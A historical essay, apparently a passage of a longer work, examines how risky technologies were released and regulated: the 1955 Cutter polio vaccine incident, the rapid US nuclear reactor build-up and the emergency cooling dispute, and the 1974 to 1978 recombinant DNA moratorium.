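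The complete halt was short. Inspectors visited the factories one at a time, and the service cleared Parke Davis vaccine again on 13 May and Lilly's on 15 May. By 27 May all six companies had accepted new requirements for uniform sampling and more tests at two critical stages of production, including tests on the final containers. The government turned its guidelines into binding standards, stationed scientists in the plants, and set up a larger division to oversee vaccines. By the autumn, investigators had found no evidence against any lot released under the new rules.

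### Counting the victims

Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases of polio linked to Cutter vaccine by late October, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated children and 20 were people in the wider community.

Evidence beyond the timing of the cases also pointed to the vaccine. Of the 61 vaccinated people paralysed by polio, 40 were first paralysed in the injected limb, a pattern that closely matched monkeys injected with live virus. Cases also appeared in Idaho, where there was no other polio at the time. The danger varied greatly between lots. Two lots accounted for 67 cases from about 44,000 injections, while two others used in schools had no linked cases. Laboratories eventually found live virus in six of 17 Cutter batches,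 according to Time's *Cutter in Court*.

*The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) later raised the total to more than 250 cases. City Journal's review of Offit's book gives 200 paralysed, 10 dead and 70,000 with mild, flu-like illness. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, from the US National Archives, gives 164 paralysed, 10 dead and 200,000 infected. The figures for paralysis and death are fairly close because investigators could trace those cases one by one, but those for mild infection can only be rough estimates, since few such patients would have seen a doctor.

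One lot from Wyeth also fell under suspicion. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes 37 cases to the company and says its report stayed confidential. The suspicion was public, however, because Langmuir and colleagues described the lot at a medical meeting in November 1955. They said several laboratories had tested it extensively and found no live virus.

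### Liability without negligence

Anne Gottsdanker, a child from Santa Barbara, lost the use of both legs after an injection of Cutter vaccine. Her case went to trial in November 1957 with that of a boy, James Phipps. The jury had to decide separately whether Cutter had been negligent, meaning less careful than it should have been, and whether it had breached an *implied warranty*. This is a promise that goods are fit for their purpose, which the law makes part of a sale even if the seller never states it.

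The jurors found no negligence. PharmTech's *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case* explains that Cutter's lawyers had shown that all five companies had trouble inactivating the virus. But the jurors wrote that they had "no alternative" but to find a breach of warranty, because the vaccine had given the children the disease it was supposed to prevent. They awarded the two children $139,000 and their parents $8,300.

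Cutter appealed, arguing that it had never sold anything to the children. A doctor had bought the vaccine from a pharmacy, and a warranty normally protected only the direct buyer. In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California Court of Appeals noted that the state already made an exception for food, so someone made ill by a sandwich could sue the manufacturer. The court saw no reason to treat vaccine differently, since it too was meant for the human body.

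The ruling moved part of the externality back to the maker. A company that must pay for any injury, even without negligence, has a reason to keep looking for flaws after it has met the official standard. But it may also decide to stop making vaccines. Offit (2006), in *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*, argues that many did. He counts 26 American vaccine makers in 1957, 17 in 1980 and four large ones in 2004, and says that Congress acted too late when it set up a compensation scheme in 1986. He concedes that mergers explain some of the fall. The Wilson Quarterly's *Test Case* considers the verdict a small part of a much larger story, and cites a 2005 medical study that found liability to be a minor deterrent to making flu vaccine. Offit's counts show that companies left, but not how much of this was due to one California judgment rather than to low profits and the later wave of lawsuits.

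### What a delay would have cost

Defenders of the rapid licence can reply that polio was paralysing children too, and that every month without a vaccine harmed more of them, though the number depended heavily on the month. Based on rates from the previous five years, the Public Health Service expected only 36 cases of polio of any kind between 20 April and 21 May among the 4.8 million children vaccinated in the charity's clinics, so the vaccine could not have prevented more than 36 cases among them in that month.

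A delay through the summer would have been far more serious. In upstate New York between May and October 1955, vaccinated children aged six to ten had 4.0 paralytic cases per 100,000 and unvaccinated children had 20.9, a difference of 16.9. By late summer about 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the 20 million the programme had scheduled, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*. As a rough estimate, applying the New York difference to both numbers implies that a lost season would have led to about 1,100 more paralytic cases among 6.5 million children, or 3,400 among 20 million.

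| | Children affected | Estimated or recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of one month in spring | 4.8 million | At most 36 cases of all kinds |
| No vaccine all season, at the coverage achieved | 6.5 million | About 1,100 paralytic cases |
| No vaccine all season, at the coverage planned | 20 million | About 3,400 paralytic cases |
| Cutter vaccine | | 158 paralytic cases recorded in 1955 |

New York may not have been typical, and its families chose whether to vaccinate, so the estimates could easily be wrong by half. They also leave out people whom vaccinated children would otherwise have infected. The country reported about 29,000 cases in 1955, half as many as in 1952, so the season's figures would roughly double in a year as bad as 1952. Despite these uncertainties, the vaccine as released, including Cutter's lots, probably prevented several times as much paralysis that summer as it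 caused. If the only alternative had been to wait until 1956, the quick licence would have been the better choice.

But there were faster ways to make the release safer. Passing on Eddy's results would not have delayed it. The government could also have begun with vaccine from the two companies whose products the trial had tested. Those companies supplied about 70 per cent of the people vaccinated that spring, and there was no clear excess of polio among people who received their vaccine. Once officials decided to rewrite the safety tests, they agreed the changes with the industry within three weeks of the suspension.

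Stricter tests reduced the supply. The government released 10.5 million cubic centimetres of vaccine in the first fortnight after licensing, but only about 1.8 million in the six weeks after it revised the tests. Two makers with a long run of good lots had begun to get inconsistent results, and some of their vaccine could not pass. Part of the summer's shortage therefore came from discovering how unreliable production was, and would have occurred whenever someone checked. If Workman's laboratory had asked for the records of failed lots in the autumn of 1954, when Eddy's monkeys fell ill, the makers would have had the winter to correct the process, while there was little polio about and the trial's result was still months away.

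## Nuclear power in the United States, 1963 to 1979: orders that outran operating experience

A faulty nuclear power station is much harder to withdraw than a bad batch of vaccine, because the station takes years to build and costs so much that its owner needs to run it for decades. American utilities still ordered dozens of large reactors in the 1960s, before they had any experience running reactors that size.

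A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water, and the steam drives a turbine, as in a coal-fired station. Westinghouse and General Electric led the American business. Westinghouse kept the water in its reactors under pressure so that it could not boil, and used a second circuit to make the steam. General Electric let the water boil in the reactor. Engineers call both designs *light-water reactors* because they use ordinary water.

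### A contract priced to lose money

Electricity companies were cautious buyers, and they knew coal far better than uranium. By 1963 General Electric had gone two years without an order for a nuclear plant. It then beat Westinghouse and the makers of conventional plants to a contract for a station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, by offering to build the whole plant for a fixed $66 million. The industry called this a *turnkey* contract, because in theory the buyer only had to turn a key to start the plant. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, reports that General Electric expected to lose money and accepted the loss to stimulate the market. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* notes that the company could afford to do so because it was far richer than any of its customers.

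In early 1964, the buyer published a report concluding that the nuclear plant would be cheaper than a coal plant on the same site. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency responsible for nuclear power, told President Johnson that this was an "economic breakthrough". Philip Sporn, who had run one of the country's largest power companies, disagreed, telling Congress that the price reflected competition between General Electric and Westinghouse and that General Electric had extrapolated it from smaller plants. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* adds that the manufacturers later acknowledged shading their prices.

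General Electric and Westinghouse sold 12 turnkey plants in the three years after Oyster Creek and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on their turnkey contracts. General Electric stopped offering these contracts in June 1966, and Westinghouse soon followed. According to Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), the low turnkey prices led many utilities to underestimate the cost of nuclear plants, and many then ordered plants without a fixed price.

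By then the utilities had other reasons to buy. Coal plants were being heavily criticised for air pollution, and a blackout across the north-east in November 1965 had strengthened the case for more capacity. Neighbouring companies were also linking their networks, so each could build a bigger station and sell the surplus. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer in the middle of coal country, chose two General Electric reactors of 1,065 megawatts each.

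### Seventy-five reactors in four years

Walker gives the orders for the four years that Sporn later called the "great bandwagon market".

| Year | Reactors ordered | From General Electric | From Westinghouse | From others | Nuclear share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 47% |

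Reactor makers increased their designs from 500 to 800 and then to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. They called this "design by extrapolation". Building larger plants saved money because each needs only one site, one control room and one set of foundations. The makers had enlarged coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, apparently with success, and they allowed generous margins for error.

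It took years to learn whether the margins were generous enough. Oyster Creek began commercial operation in 1969, six years after it was ordered. In that time the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. If Oyster Creek's first year of service had revealed a flaw that the larger plants shared, their owners would have had to correct it in stations already under construction. A LessWrong *Book Review* of the history *Safe Enough?* compares the leap to building 100-seat airliners right after the First World War and planning to fly them into the 1970s.

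Experience with the new giant coal plants was also becoming less reassuring. "We hoped the new machines would run just like the old ones," one utility executive complained in the late 1960s, but they did not. Problems at even a small reactor could take years to diagnose and fix. In October 1966 fuel partly melted at Fermi, a 65-megawatt demonstration plant in Michigan that used liquid sodium instead of water. Two pieces of zirconium, which the builders had installed as a safety measure, had come loose and blocked the coolant. Engineers needed months to find the cause and more than two years to remove the pieces.

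### Who bore the risk, and who checked it

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. The government provided most of the coverage for a modest fee, and private insurers provided the rest. Supporters could argue that no company would build reactors without such a limit, and that the act guaranteed some money for victims. But it also left people outside the industry to bear the cost of any damage above the limit.

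Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $3 billion of damage. The expected damage is $300,000 a year, but an owner who pays only the first $560 million expects to lose $56,000. A safety improvement that removed the danger for $100,000 a year would prevent more damage than it cost, but the owner would lose money by paying for it. The owner's actual share was even smaller, because the government had agreed to cover most of the $560 million.

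A regulator can correct this by requiring the improvement, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had conflicting duties. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power, while it also developed and tested nuclear weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, regularly complained that licensing plants took too long.

The AEC could grant commercial licences only after finding that reactors had "practical value", which it said required long operating experience. It therefore licensed large commercial plants as research facilities, even while announcing that nuclear power was ready for commercial use. The research licences spared utilities an antitrust review until Congress ended this exemption in December 1970.

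### The design that got ahead

All but one of the 75 reactors ordered between 1965 and 1968 were light-water reactors. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, uses this history to illustrate the economic theory of lock-in, in which one of several competing technologies can take the whole market even if it is not the best. This can happen when technologies improve as more people adopt them, because makers learn from each unit they build.

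For example, suppose two designs each cost $100 million at first. Design A becomes $5 million cheaper with each plant that uses it, and design B becomes $7 million cheaper. If the first five plants all use design A, the sixth will cost $75 million with A and $100 million with B. A sensible buyer chooses A, and so does the next one, although B would have cost only $65 million if the first five plants had used it.

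In Cowan's account, light water got its head start from early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy chose a Westinghouse light-water reactor for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, which went to sea in 1954. The AEC then picked Westinghouse to design the first large civilian power reactor, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The agency also owned the costly plants that enriched uranium for light-water fuel, so the industry did not have to build any. The turnkey contracts then greatly enlarged this lead.

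Cowan writes that experts consider light water inferior to other designs. This claim is harder to establish than light water's head start, because no rival had as much money or practical experience behind it, and problems with a design may not appear until it is built. But lock-in matters even if light water was the best choice, because by the end of the 1960s, the discovery of a serious flaw in light-water reactors would have affected nearly every nuclear plant in the country.

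### What has to happen after a pipe breaks

The core of a large reactor holds about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin rods. Water flows between the rods and keeps their metal casing, or *cladding*, at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit. If a big pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, because it depends on the water to slow neutrons. But the radioactive material already in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt the core.

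The emergency core cooling system therefore has to flood the core with fresh water within a minute or so. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account from the time of the dispute, experts expected that if the system failed, the core would start to melt within minutes and could burn through the steel vessel within an hour. Within about a day, it would melt through the concrete floor of the *containment*, the sealed building around the reactor.

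For years the AEC had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity from any accident. By 1966 its advisers doubted that the building could survive if a large core melted, so public safety depended on emergency cooling. The AEC appointed a task force under William Ergen, a reactor specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen warned that the task force's report might be too optimistic.

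The report came out in October 1967. It expressed confidence in the cooling systems but admitted that molten fuel might breach the containment. The AEC announced it in a press release that left out the findings.

Proper tests were already behind schedule. The main project was a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers would deliberately cause a loss of coolant. In 1967 they planned to run the first tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC expected them in late 1974. Poor management by the contractor, a change of goals and stricter construction standards all delayed the project.

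Annual spending on light-water safety research also fell, from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million, partly because the AEC preferred to develop a newer type of reactor. Budget officials asked why the research was needed when the AEC was already licensing plants as safe. Reactor makers also thought much of it was unnecessary.

### The Idaho and Oak Ridge experiments

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small-scale tests to support the main project. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the emergency coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break.

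The model was a poor copy of a power station. Its core was nine inches long instead of twelve feet, and it had a single cooling loop where a commercial plant has two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. The tests therefore could not show that a real system would fail, but they contradicted computer predictions of the model's behavior, and the case for the real systems depended on similar programs.

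Meanwhile, researchers at Oak Ridge were heating fuel rods. Industry tests had suggested that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but at Oak Ridge it sometimes swelled by more than 100 per cent, enough to obstruct the flow of water between the rods. The makers also said the cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees, but Oak Ridge found that it became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. If brittle rods shattered and the core collapsed, water could no longer circulate through it.

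Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering, to review the problem. Hanauer learned that the Idaho laboratory was about to lay off eight of the twelve people working on the supporting tests. Staff there had also dismantled the test model, and there was no money to reassemble it.

The AEC tried to keep the results inside the agency and at first did not tell even the Joint Committee. The Washington Post reported them on its front page on 26 May 1971.

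### Criteria set in a month

On 19 June 1971 the commissioners announced interim criteria for emergency cooling without waiting for Hanauer's final report. After a pipe break, the cladding had to stay below 2,300 degrees, and no more than 1 per cent of it could react with water or steam. Makers also had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure would be lost, as it had been in Idaho.

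This was a real concession to the new evidence, but a manageable one. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, every reactor operating or awaiting a licence could comply. Walker reports that a few plants would have to reduce their peak power, by 2 per cent at one New York reactor and by 7 or 8 per cent at two in Florida.

Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than 50 applications under review, some regions were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was due to open hearings on licensing delays on 22 June. President Nixon had just put a new kind of reactor at the centre of his energy policy. The regulatory staff believed the criteria were cautious enough to protect the public while research continued, but the AEC stopped funding the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments that June. William Cottrell, who directed the laboratory's safety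 research, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after such an accident.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had joined the licensing case over the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. In July 1971 it published a report on the Idaho tests, and two national television networks covered it the same evening. When the group's members visited Oak Ridge in November, they were surprised to find that the AEC's own experts shared most of their doubts. That month the AEC agreed to hold a national hearing on the criteria. The hearing opened in January 1972 and lasted, with breaks, until July 1973.

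The AEC's statutory committee of outside safety advisers did not take part in the hearing. Its chairman explained in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (Siess, 1972) that the committee gave the public advice only in written consensus reports. The hearing therefore depended on people from the agency and its laboratories, many of whom did not defend the official position. Daniel Ford, the economist who organised the scientists' case, testified in August 1972 that he was astonished by how many of them openly disagreed with it.

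The dispute was over whether the AEC could license a plant on calculations it had not yet been able to check. Cottrell's staff had already told the AEC that the 2,300-degree limit might not keep the cladding from becoming brittle in every case, and that the criteria did not explain how the core would keep its shape. Some of Hanauer's task force considered the computer programs unproven on important points, although most thought the designs were conservative. Few people in either group were predicting a disaster.

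The AEC kept issuing licences while the hearing continued. Judge McGowan (1974), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission*, recounts what happened to the 31 safety objections in the Pilgrim case. The licensing board rejected 17, the group waived three, and ten challenged the AEC's general rules or cooling criteria. The board refused to consider challenges to the criteria because the national hearing would deal with them. It took evidence on the one remaining objection. Pilgrim received its licence in September 1972, ten months before the national hearing ended, and McGowan's court upheld it.

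The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973 and lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. The critics won a stricter standard, but they did not get a halt in licensing.

### The split and Three Mile Island

In October 1974 Congress voted to break up the AEC, whose handling of the dispute had damaged its credibility. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors, and a separate agency took over research and development. The split removed the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, but the NRC inherited the reactors the AEC had approved.

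On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The plant had been in commercial service for three months and belonged to General Public Utilities, whose subsidiary had ordered Oyster Creek. The emergency cooling started as designed. But the operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the flow, and about half the core melted.

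The hearings had focused on a sudden break in the largest pipe, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak and a human mistake. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck at a similar reactor operating in Ohio, and the operators had also cut the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, urged the company to alert its customers, but no alert reached Three Mile Island. A manager at the new regulator admitted afterwards that "nobody ever really thought there would be a crisis", according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

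### The cost of slowing down

Defenders of the fast build-up can point out that the containment at Three Mile Island held. Federal agencies estimated that the two million people living nearest received an average dose of about one millirem, less than the dose from a chest X-ray. The fears about emergency cooling also proved exaggerated. The Idaho reactor finally ran its first major test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted.

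Meanwhile, coal smoke was killing people every year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time produces about seven terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If coal smoke causes ten early deaths per terawatt-hour, producing that electricity from coal would cause about 70 early deaths a year. For 50 such reactors that utilities never built, the total over 30 years would be about 105,000. But caution was only one reason utilities didn't build them. Orders had fallen to a handful a year by 1975, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

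In 1971, the Union of Concerned Scientists demanded a halt in new operating licences. Four reactors were then under consideration, so under the same assumptions, a one-year halt would have caused about 280 deaths if coal had replaced them. If a catastrophic accident would have killed 10,000 people, the halt would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of one by at least 2.8 percentage points. That seems unlikely, since the full tests were still more than three years away.

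Earlier testing would have been much cheaper than a halt. Under the 1967 schedule, the first results from tests with nuclear fuel would have arrived in 1971, when the AEC needed them to set its criteria. The cut in light-water safety research saved about $7 million a year, roughly a tenth of the price of the Oyster Creek plant. Funding the tests would not have delayed any plants, though more money alone might not have kept the tests on schedule, given the contractor's other problems.

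## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982: a research moratorium that held, and how it was relaxed

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had never stopped issuing licences while it worked out its cooling rule, which it settled seven months before the biologists' request.

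### Gene splicing and the fear of it

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. They splice the piece they want into a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and get a bacterium to take up the plasmid. The bacterium then copies the foreign piece every time it divides, so a single cell grows into a colony, or *clone*, containing billions of copies of it. Cohen recalls in *The Manipulation of Genes* that his group named these composite molecules "chimeras", after the mythical creature that was part lion, part goat and part serpent.

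In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, put frog genes into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which began to transcribe them. If bacteria could transcribe animal genes, they might one day make insulin or other drugs. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that this experiment raised both the commercial hopes for the technique and the alarm about it.

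The alarm had begun two years earlier, in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, so an escaped strain might spread a cancer gene through the population. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment. By 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids to do much the same thing, and Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

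### A pause with two ways out

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They advised caution, but not a halt, in work with other animal DNA. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

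Their pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards *or* had found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The "or" turned out to matter a great deal. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when they could argue for an end to the pause. (The 2023 open letter on AI asked instead for a pause of at least six months.)

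The meeting took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the organisers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session to leave aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit, but decided against it. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) considers the meeting together with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into effect a month later.

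The conference had hardly any new evidence about the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that the dangers had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and that nothing was known about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals. They still concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

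| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
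| High | Work whose products could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Deferred | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that make a potentially harmful product | No work for the time being |

Weakened bacteria made the compromise possible. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a ten-litre culture holds ten trillion bacteria and one in a million escapes from the laboratory. Of the ten million that escape, 100,000 will survive if one in a hundred can live outside. If the strain is so weak that only one in 100 million can, there will be about one survivor for every ten cultures. Researchers then do not have to know what the foreign gene would do, provided that tests have confirmed the strain is that weak.

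The pause ended because scientists had a plausible method of containment, although no one had yet measured the danger. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, met right after the conference and adopted its draft statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. At a public hearing on the draft guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that the scientists who wrote the rules might seem to have an interest in them. Other critics objected that privately funded laboratories would not have to follow the rules.

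### Why scientists complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Cook-Deegan says only that no violations are known. The evidence supports no stronger claim, because nobody was inspecting laboratories. Still, the field was small, researchers gossiped, and historians have had fifty years to look, so a violation would probably have come to light.

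Few scientists could do the experiments, and the most important of them had agreed to wait. The frog experiment had used Cohen's plasmid and an enzyme from Boyer's laboratory, and both men signed the letter. Rivals abroad were not rushing ahead either. A British government working party had reported on the hazards in January 1975, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped guide the research on both sides of the Atlantic.

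The signatories had no power to punish anyone, but most American laboratories in the field depended on NIH grants. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School thought the dangers "imaginary", but everyone investigators interviewed in his laboratory said he followed the guidelines. When a campaign group discovered in 1977 that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the agency held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months before clearing him. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without telling them. He resigned as head of his department, and the NIH ended several of his grants. Both cases came after the moratorium, but scientists in 1974 were just as aware that they depended on NIH funding.

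Complying was also easy. The pause lasted seven months and allowed most gene splicing to continue, and no one yet had a product to sell. Diabetics could already buy insulin from pigs and cattle, so no patient was asking why the experiments had stopped. Even the drug company Eli Lilly halted its work until after Asilomar, according to Johnson, who led research at the company. A ten-year ban on all gene splicing would have been much harder to accept, and the same scientists might well have broken it.

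### Patents and the insulin race

Commercial activity did not pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter, because the legal deadline for filing was close. Morrow refused to sign away his claim as an inventor and asked how anyone could patent methods that the NIH had mostly paid for. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, reported that colleagues worried how it would look to file while telling other scientists to "go slow". Cohen later said that Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this requirement controlled anything.

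In April 1976 Boyer founded Genentech with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist. The company set out to make human insulin in bacteria, in competition with Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a UCSF group under Howard Goodman and William Rutter. All three wanted to be first to get the insulin gene, though the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) cautions against calling this simply a race, because the university departments and the company had different goals.

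The guidelines affected who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Anyone who cloned the natural human gene needed a laboratory of the highest containment level, with air locks and showers. Gilbert's group eventually worked in one in Britain and cloned only rat genes there. Boyer asked chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build an insulin gene from scratch, which avoided the restrictions on natural animal DNA. This got around the rules but arguably also served their purpose, since a gene assembled letter by letter cannot contain an unknown virus. Genentech announced bacterial human insulin in September 1978 and signed a contract with Lilly.

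### The breach at San Francisco

The UCSF group had cloned the rat insulin gene first, using a plasmid it was not yet allowed to use. Researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed the plasmid, pBR322, to be easier to work with and less likely to pass between bacteria. The NIH committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, heard about the approval secondhand by telephone and started work.

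His laboratory learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. Ullrich kept working with the clones and confirmed in early March that he had the insulin gene. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after Rutter discussed the matter with the deputy director of the NIH. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the first attempt.

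*Science* published the story on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, but they destroyed it more than six weeks after the February meeting. A journalist who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

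The breach endangered nobody. Tests completed that May showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified it in July. The plasmid Ullrich switched to was less safe, but he could not have known that in February. The lead in his field could change from day to day, while the committee overseeing it met once a quarter. The NIH office that ran the system called itself "desperately understaffed".

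The NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. Twenty years later, when the university sued Lilly over the university's insulin patent, an appeals court held that breaking the guidelines would not have mattered to a patent examiner. The patent claims failed for other reasons. A scientist who broke the rules therefore risked his grants and reputation, but in this case the breach did not affect the patent.

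### Cambridge and Congress

Some of the public wanted more caution than the scientists did. In the summer of 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on it. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier work and appointed a panel of residents, most of them with no background in the field, to study the question. After several months the panel recommended allowing the research with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council lifted the moratorium in February 1977.

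This was a full review, since the work stopped until the reviewers reported. It also harmed the industry less than one might expect. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in Greater Boston helped commercial biotechnology to operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. One likely reason is that companies could plan around settled rules more easily than around neighbourhood disputes that might reopen at any time.

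Congress came close to regulating the whole field. In March 1977, it was considering two bills, and most people expected a law. That month, protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences with a banner demanding "public debate before private profit". Members of Congress introduced fourteen more bills over the next few years, but none passed. A law could have covered private firms, which the NIH guidelines did not, although Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed the guidelines voluntarily.

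He attributes the failure to several causes: the NIH committee had begun to work and had added members from outside science, more scientists had come to think an accident unlikely, the first cloned genes had made the benefits easier to see, and biologists had lobbied hard. He adds that news of the UCSF breach might have changed the outcome if it had come out that spring, when the case against a law rested on trust in the scientists. The silence about the breach at the May press conference may therefore have affected policy more than the use of the plasmid did.

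### Did evidence or industry relax the rules?

The NIH began to loosen its guidelines in late 1978. Johnson, of Lilly, attributes the change to practical experience and the judgement of specialists in infectious disease and containment. He points out that most of the scientists invited to Asilomar were molecular biologists. On this view, the specialists corrected strict rules written by people who knew little about epidemics. Yi, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, argues that a political movement for deregulation and private ownership contributed to the change, and that by the late 1970s commercial interests were displacing concern about safety.

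A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the best-known risk experiments, which tested something close to the original fear. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters, and put its complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*. They then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection, and none of the mice became infected.

To interpret that result, the team also had to know how infectious the viral DNA was alone. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus. A typical infective dose of injected DNA was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. An escaped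 gut bacterium would have to deliver its viral DNA by much the same route as in the feeding test.

The experiments covered only one virus and a weakened strain of bacteria, and they did not address antibiotic resistance. In one variant, a virus that infects bacteria carried two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end. Injecting it infected some mice, though much less readily than polyoma itself. The results made the worst fear look very unlikely but did not show that every combination was safe.

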